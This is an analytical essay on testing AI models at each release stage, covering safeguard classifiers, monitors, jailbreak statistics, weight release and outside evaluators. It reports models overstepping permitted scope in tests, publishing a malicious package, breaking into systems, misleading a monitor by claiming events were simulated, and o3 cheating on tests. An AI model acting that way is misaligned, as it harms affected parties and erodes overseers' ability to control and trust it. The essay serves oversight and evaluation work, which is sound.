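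Instructions can also become less effective as a run gets longer. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope at points where Mythos 5 was about to do harm. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. A developer that tests instructions only at the start of a conversation would miss this effect.

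Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise with conflicting evidence about what was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the surroundings were in fact simulated.

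### Checking an agent that works alone

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that lets it work with less supervision. A classifier checks actions before the agent takes them, unless the user has already allowed them. If the classifier denies three in a row, the user has to decide. Cyber evaluators don't use this safeguard because it would block too much of their work, but Anthropic replayed three of the incidents to see what the classifier would have done.

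| Model | What the model did | Actions that auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its target | 55% |
| Research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 7% |

Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped the first two. It may have missed the third because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. The replay shows how a safeguard that works on one agent's behaviour can fail on another's. It is easy to repeat whenever the agent or the classifier changes.

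A separate monitor, which reads records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the figure rose to about 50%. The model's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. FAR.AI had praised ChatGPT agent's monitor for reading the reasoning, since this can reveal what the agent intends. Because reasoning can either help or mislead a monitor, developers should test the monitor with and without it.

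### Preparing and running the tests

Before testing a new tool, a developer should list what the tool lets the model read, change and send, and whose text it will bring into the model's context. The list should cover combinations with existing tools, such as access to the user's email combined with a browser that can send data.

The developer gives the model at least the tools that users will have and raises the token limit until the test score stops rising. If the money runs out first, the developer should report the score as a lower bound on the model's capability. Testing at several token limits also shows what a poorly funded attacker could achieve.

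To test how a model handles hostile instructions, testers should put them in every place the model reads from, including files, calendar entries and tool results. They should run the tests once on the model alone and once with all the safeguards on.

The test itself needs limits too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that it now asks of partners who test unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards:

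- Keep the test in a sealed environment by default, and check that it is sealed before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, without internet access and under close supervision.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way round it.
- State what the model may do as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
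- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The advice to instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is none, is especially useful. The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, whereas a false claim that there is no internet gives the model a reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise.

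Tests in a sealed environment can miss abilities that only appear online. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well. Anthropic doesn't ban such tests of unreleased models, but it wants to work out with the evaluator beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

### Tools that customers add

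A developer can list the tools in its own app, but not the ones that customers will connect through an API. One customer may attach a payment system and another a laboratory robot. The EU code treats additional tools as a possible reason for a new assessment, and OpenAI promised to reassess GPT-Live's cyber safeguards before enabling more tools. Both depend on the developer knowing which tools are being added.

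A developer can test kinds of tools. Most tools do one or more of six things: read private data, read text written by strangers, change or delete records, spend money, run code, or control equipment. The developer could build a simulated tool for each and test all 15 pairs, then add the larger combinations that look most dangerous. This would miss details of particular products, but it would cover far more of what customers build than testing only the developer's own tools.

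Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a "safety buffer" by applying protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, because many people can improve a model cheaply after its release. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. In AISI's hacking tests, giving the best models more tokens, with no other change, let them complete tasks about seven times as long. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a buffer large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

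The developer's safeguards can still check what passes between the model and a customer's tool, but the developer usually sees only the tool's description and the text it returns. If a customer labels a live database "test copy", the model is in much the same position as Claude was when its prompt wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Developers can test how a model responds by giving it mislabelled tools in a simulation, adding signs that the label is wrong, and recording whether the model stops to ask.

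Only the customer knows the whole configuration, so the customer has to do some of the testing. Anthropic's practices for evaluators don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. For those customers, a developer could at least publish the kinds of tools, token limits and run lengths that its tests covered. A company planning to let an agent work on its payment system for 30 hours could then see, for example, that the developer had tested no runs longer than two hours.

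## Testing before access is widened to more users

When a developer opens a model to more people without changing its weights, tools or filters, earlier test results about its abilities mostly still apply, but results about its safeguards may not. The model can do the same things for a new user as for a vetted customer, though the developer still needs a safety margin because some new users will be better than the testers at drawing out its abilities. A filter that held up for a thousand security professionals was tested on people who mostly had no wish to break it. The public includes fraudsters, bored teenagers and people in distress, who together will make far more attempts to get past it.

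### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

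The safeguard is equally good in every row. Suppose that one user in 10,000 tries 20 times to get dangerous help. A trial with 1,000 users would probably include no such person. A service with 100 million users would have 10,000 of them, who would make 200,000 attempts and succeed about 20 times.

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If testers make n independent attempts to cause a failure and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. They would need 30,000 attempts without a success to show a rate below one in 10,000, and 300,000 for one in 100,000. Software can make that many attempts, but it tends to try variations on the same few ideas, so its attempts provide less evidence than the formula suggests.

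### Why attempts are not independent

If one in 10,000 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds, that may be because one person in 10,000 knows a trick that works every time. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success. If success depends on knowing the trick, there is only a 9.5% chance that anyone in the group knows it, but that person would succeed in all ten attempts. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. A small trial is therefore more likely to find no failures in the safeguards than a calculation assuming independent attempts would predict, and the first failure is more likely to be serious. Once somebody posts the trick online, more people can use it and the earlier rate no longer applies.

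Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. AISI had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback from the filters. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept looking.

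Universal jailbreaks also weaken an argument OpenAI makes in the same card, that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. If an attack needs five steps and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 tries, provided the steps are independent. If one jailbreak gets through all five barriers, the attack succeeds once in ten tries. OpenAI tested for this by applying the best universal jailbreak from its automated search to long hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the first version of the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. That last result covers a single known attack, so it isn't the failure rate to expect for the next one.

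The same problem affects layers of safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the severe prompts in a set of difficult biology prompts, and OpenAI's monitor missed 5.2% of the dangerous cases in a separate test set. If both layers were applied to the same requests and their failures were independent, about 0.3% would get past both. If they tended to fail on the same requests, the figure could be as high as 5.2%. OpenAI sensibly trains the model's refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of both layers together can show how well that works.

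Dependence can also help the developer, because a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account. In the example of 100 million users, closing each hostile account after five attempts would cut the number of attempts from 200,000 to 50,000, and the expected successes from 20 to five. The real benefit would be smaller because some people would open new accounts. Anthropic relies on this effect too. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

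### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer such abilities to all users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

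On 9 June Anthropic decided that it had the safeguards it needed for a general release, and launched one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Its classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. They send these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but went to the existing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.

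Anthropic published a fair amount of evidence for the decision. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which paid people to find flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak. One partner sent harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic also reported that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. The announcement doesn't give the failure rate or number of testing hours that would have been enough.

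The Commerce Department soon barred foreigners from using either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the order (Fortune, 2026). A jailbreak had prompted the order, and when Fable returned around 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026).

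That is a good result for one filter, but if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's ability to notice the failed attempts therefore matters about as much as the filter itself.

The restricted release couldn't have established how well Fable's safeguards work, because partners use Mythos with the cyber classifiers lifted. Their use can show how much the model helps with real security work and what a person might do after getting past Fable's classifiers. Mythos is also more than an early stage of Fable, since Anthropic kept both versions in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Each group of users has its own configuration, so the safeguards need to be tested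 separately for each group.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, wanted the model to go first to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said this was because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the government wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The preview began on 26 June, and Quartz (2026) reported that it included about 20 partners.

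General release followed on 9 July, after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It is unclear what results were required. Axios quoted a source who said the administration had approved the release and a White House official who denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI said that companies and the government did not yet have concrete standards for such releases. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking the decision.

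OpenAI published its own results at both stages, which makes them easy to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the card for general release give the same forecast of how often the model would break OpenAI's harassment policy, about 8.6 times in 100,000 turns of conversation. Reusing the forecast was reasonable because, in the 13 days between the two stages, the model's weights hadn't been made public and it hadn't gained a new type of input. The main addition to the later card's introduction is OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that users whose requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model.

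The forecast has an important gap when access widens, because it represents people who were talking to GPT-5.5, and a model that is better at hacking may attract people who had no use for the old one. OpenAI made the forecast by having the new model answer samples of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, leaving out conversations with images or sound. These samples still represent the public much better than 20 partners could.

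OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, before any outside users had access. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and would slow development until it had the safeguards the framework requires. Restrictions on internal use matter because staff are users too, and an agent that might break out of a test can do so from an employee's account.

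OpenAI had published the framework long before, so the condition for Astra was public, at least in outline, but it left OpenAI to judge when the safeguards were good enough. The delay can't have been very long, since developers could connect GPT-Live to GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, and OpenAI has published a system card for the model. A short delay doesn't suggest carelessness if the missing safeguards were mostly security measures, such as isolated test environments, which engineers can build in weeks.

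### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

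The expected harm depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success can do. If each success with a new model can do ten times as much damage, the safeguard has to let through a tenth as many attempts to keep the expected harm the same. A safeguard result that justified one general release may therefore be too weak for the next, even if the classifiers work as well as before.

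Johnson reports that Amodei also announced a six-week delay to a frontier model, which could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. But Amodei didn't name a failure rate or test that the classifiers would have to pass. Publishing a target would help attackers much less than publishing the classifiers' exact weaknesses. Anthropic could say, for example, that outside testers must spend a stated number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that any new jailbreak must be blocked within a stated time. Without a published target, outsiders will learn that the classifiers have met the standard only when Anthropic starts releasing models again.

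### What a limited release can teach

A limited release is a good way to find out whether safeguards get in the way of users' work. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to know whether legitimate users could still finish normal work, and that their feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays. Security professionals are well suited to this because their ordinary requests look much like an attacker's. They also run the model for hours inside real companies' systems, where it may do things that no test writer thought of.

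Partners are poorly suited to testing how well a safeguard withstands attack. The company knows who they are, they could lose access and perhaps a contract, and most have nothing to gain from a jailbreak. If 20 partners ran 30,000 sessions without a serious incident, the formula above would put the rate of serious incidents below one in 10,000, but only for sessions like theirs. The rate among people who want to do harm could be a thousand times higher.

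Selected users also differ from the public in more ordinary ways. They are adults at work, often with colleagues who check the result. Few will confide in the model, ask it for medical advice in a language the developer barely tested, or believe everything it tells them. Developers therefore learn very little about emotional reliance or self-harm from a trial with companies. They would learn more about those risks from a small random sample of ordinary users who have agreed to take part than from a large group of experts.

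Companies can pay testers to attack a model, which partners have no motive to do. Starting on 3 June, before the preview opened, four private organisations spent more than a month trying to get past GPT-5.6's safeguards. But a few dozen skilled people can't try as many different things as a hundred million users would. This is the best argument for widening access in several steps. If a company goes from 1,000 users to 10,000 and then 100,000, each step brings roughly ten times as many attempts, and a trick known to one person in 10,000 will probably surface while the company can still close access quickly. The steps help only if the company waits long enough at each one to find the trick and fix it.

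### Who gets to go first

The objection to giving some users early access is that a company or government decides who benefits. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. OpenAI's executives couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. A hospital or a small software firm might have needed help with its security as much as any of the 20 partners, with no way to ask for it.

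OpenAI raised the objection itself, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad, and shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but its argument is consistent with its finding that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If so, every week of restricted access deprives defenders of useful help.

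The usual reply is that early users pass on much of the benefit. When a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs it is safer. A head start for defenders also has value only if attackers don't get the model on the same day. These reasons seem enough to justify a 13-day restriction.

The case for restricting access is much less convincing when the restrictions last for years or when partners are chosen in private. Published criteria and an open application would answer much of the objection. Both companies have moved in this direction, and OpenAI lets individuals and organisations verify their identity and request fuller access for defensive cyber work. The companies still decide who qualifies, but applicants at least know that they can apply.

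### Publishing the weights

Releasing the weights fully answers the objection about gatekeepers, since anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, but it is the one way of widening access that a developer can't reverse. Anthropic was able to take Fable and Mythos offline in June, add a classifier and bring them back. If it had published the weights, the jailbreak would have mattered little, because people could have run the models without any classifier.

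Once a model's weights are released, nobody can close a user's account, limit the number of attempts or patch the copies people have downloaded. Anyone running the model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals, and if one person does this well and shares the result, others can use it too. A developer should therefore assume that the safeguards will fail, and decide whether to release the weights based on what the model can do without them.

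In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
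| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

When the models run on a company's own servers, o1 looks much safer than GPT-4o because it has about as much knowledge but usually refuses to answer. If both models' weights were public, the refusals shown in the last column would matter little, and the two would look about equally risky. Bowen and colleagues similarly concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through an API as long as its weights stayed secure. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They also stressed that their danger thresholds were only illustrative.

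As of July 2025, developers who publish their models' weights had reported the least about safety testing. Meta gave one vague sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, Alibaba reported only basic tests with safeguards on for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Tests with safeguards off matter most for these models, so their developers should have reported the most.

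Before publishing weights, a developer should run those tests on a version it has trained to be good at the dangerous task, with every tool and as much computing power as a well-funded group could afford. Tests on the original model alone would miss what others could train it to do. The margin below the danger level also has to be wider than for a hosted model. If someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, the developer can reassess a hosted model and restrict access to it, but can only warn people about a model whose weights are public.

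It is still worthwhile for the developer to offer the model on its own servers first. The developer can see what people try to do with the model, and may discover a dangerous ability while it can still keep the weights private. But a year without incident on those servers doesn't count as evidence that the weights would be safe alone, because the model was running with filters and account checks.

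## Outside testers: when they are needed and what access they need

A developer can make all the decisions described so far on its own, from reusing an old score to publishing the weights. It chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and earns money if the release goes ahead. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a good result and may understand some dangers better than the developer's staff. But outside evaluators can judge only what the developer lets them see, in the time it gives them.

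### What an outsider adds

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) presents outside evaluation as a response to the worry that companies judge the safety of their own models. Outside evaluation helps most when the evaluators bring their own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI's outside tests included SecureBio's virology questions and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. If the evaluator keeps its questions secret, the developer can't train the model on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that privacy must therefore protect the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model.

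A company may also examine its records more closely when it has to show them to an outsider. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July 2026 for break-ins by its models, it missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might not have found this incident without METR's review. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

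OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two other kinds of outside work. Subject experts can try a model on realistic tasks and judge how much it would help a novice. Biologists did this for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, using a version that answers any request. Outsiders can also review the developer's methods without repeating its tests. OpenAI chose such a review before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models because its own test involved deliberately training the models to be dangerous, and few outside groups could run an experiment that large. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the training. A review takes far fewer resources than a second test, but the reviewers still rely on the developer's data.

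### What the EU code asks for

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. These requirements include no separate criterion for independence, such as a rule about who pays the evaluators.

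Appendix 3.4 sets out what any evaluation team needs, whether it works for the developer or not:

| Need | What the code suggests or requires |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | For example a relevant PhD, a widely used test of the team's own design, or three years' work in the field |
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards, and where appropriate the model's written reasoning and internal calculations |
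| Information | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most of them |
| Resources | Computing power for long and repeated runs, staff, and engineers to fix faults |

Access to a model's reasoning and internal calculations matters because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better then than with users. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in May 2026 that outsiders need deeper access for this reason. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also call for evaluations that go beyond sending a model questions and reading its answers. To test whether a new voice filter stops fraud, however, testers may need only an ordinary account and a version without the filter.

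The code gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum. It says the right amount of time depends on the risk and on how new the method is, so an evaluator repeating earlier hacking tasks could reasonably take less, while one designing the first study of spoken fraud might need more. Signatories also may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission. This protects secret test questions, but a developer that normally logs everything has to arrange a separate channel.

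A signatory doesn't need outside testers for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model counts as similarly safe to one the signatory has already assessed. The second is when the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the test takes another 20, the company has to start at least eight weeks before release. That's manageable for a planned feature, but not for one that a product team proposes about a month before launch. The exemption could also become too easy to use, because Appendix 3.5 doesn't mention pay or a right to publish. A company could hold an open call on terms that few good evaluators would accept, then report that it found nobody.

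### When a new stage calls for them again

The code's rules on outside evaluators apply only when it requires a full assessment. Lighter tests at a company's trigger points don't have to follow Appendix 3, so a signatory that decides a new voice is not a material change doesn't have to consider whether outsiders should test it. A signatory that does a full assessment because it is adding a code tool would normally need outsiders to test for cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, but could argue that their earlier work on manipulation is still valid.

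UK AISI suggests more specific occasions for retesting: after a significant update, and when a developer connects a new tool such as web search, lets the model handle longer texts, or opens an API for fine-tuning. It also suggests retesting after outside advances, such as a new kind of agent software, which can make an unchanged model more capable.

Outside testers are probably most useful when safeguards change. A company's engineers know how their filter works and tend to attack it in the ways they designed it to resist. A new outside test is therefore worthwhile whenever a stage relies on a filter that nobody outside the company has tried to break. It is also worthwhile when a capability score is close to the danger level, because small choices by the testers could then decide the result. The same is true before a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't correct a mistake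 afterwards.

### Time and access in practice

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks before a major launch. The same month, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* described METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than earlier models. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. METR also caught o3 trying to cheat on its tests. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

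METR's comment on the scores matters most to anyone who wants to reuse them later. If the developer uses a low score from a hurried test as the baseline for its next three stages, the error in that score carries over to all three.

Early access can make up for some of this. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Testers of GPT-5.6 gained time because the release was staged. The four private groups that attacked its safeguards had about 16 working days before the preview opened and a total of about 24 before general release, which is more than the code's 20 days.

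An earlier version's behaviour can change during testing, as ChatGPT agent's did partway through SecureBio's tests. The evaluator therefore needs to know which version it has, which safeguards are on and what will change before launch. It then needs a day or two with the final configuration to check that the earlier results still hold.

Outside tests also tend to follow new models rather than new features. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 sets of model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, three of them done without the developers' involvement. Every entry is for a model or group of models, and none is for a tool or modality added to an existing model. The list has nothing between November 2025 and June 2026. METR specialises in what models can do on their own, so I wouldn't expect it to test voices, but a new browser or code tool would be well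 within its field.

Testers' right to publish is another weak point. Under the contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025, testers needed the company's written approval before publishing. Outputs of any version not yet released to the general public counted as confidential. The most informative outside tests use a version with few safeguards, which the public never gets, so under these terms the results could stay confidential even after launch. A tester who found a problem during a limited preview would also need permission to warn the people waiting for general release. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports under these terms.

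### Government institutes

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests models before release. OpenAI named both among its testers for o3. In 2026 the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, and Britain's AISI got past that model's safeguards in every round.

A government tester doesn't need a developer's money, and it can draw on officials who know about weapons and real attacks. But the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter pointed out that AISI has no regulation to enforce. They admired its hiring of people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those hires make the institute more skilled, but they also show how few qualified testers there are.

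Governments have other interests too. An official who wants a domestic company to stay ahead may want a quick test, and one who wants to use the model for defence may care less about its effect on lonely teenagers. A government's involvement also does not guarantee a public standard, as the conflicting accounts of who approved GPT-5.6 showed.

The first draft of the EU code would have involved the regulator more directly. The Decoder reported that the draft asked for enough independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final version, the company appoints the evaluators. The AI Office can now test models itself under the AI Act, but it does not have to test every release.

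### METR inside Anthropic

Testing a finished model shortly before launch misses whatever happened earlier. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which an evaluator can't test by sending questions to a model.

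One alternative is to assess the company at regular intervals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered one month and wasn't tied to any launch.

Anthropic went further in September, when Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions. SecureBio and the consulting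 firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how a change in access can affect a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. In November, METR published two documents based on much wider access.

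| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | The internal risk report only | A private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

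The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of their safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

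That distinction matters a great deal in a staged release, because a conclusion that a model is safe may still hold after it gets a new tool if the conclusion rests on working safeguards, but loses its basis if it rests on the model's limited abilities and the tool extends them. Somebody reading only Anthropic's "low" rating would not have known which of these reasons was behind it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside opinion is most valuable on judgements like whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company's obligations depend on them.

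However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. This trade-off will probably last, since an evaluator who sees more will see more secrets. The old arrangement was still worse, because the evaluator hadn't seen the evidence either.

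In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. SE Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

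I think the objection about authority is right. An evaluator that can't stop a release provides information but doesn't regulate, which limits what anyone should infer from the arrangement. The objection about closeness is harder to settle. Companies give METR model access and free usage, but it accepts no payment for this work, and its two reviews contain conclusions that a friendly assessor would have been tempted to soften.

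### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise to Amodei's in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
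| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could be awkward in a staged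 release, since an internal model may be released to customers next. The announcement doesn't address whether Transluce could then publish the results.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain Apollo's own limits essential.

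Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four partners seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

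The programme's scope limits its usefulness for staged releases more than its access does. OpenAI describes these first assessments as covering models during training and internal use. Nobody on the list is assigned to check a new voice, an image filter or the decision to give a feature to another hundred million people. OpenAI still relies on separate testers, engaged for particular launches, to do that work.

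### Three dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who will answer their questions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

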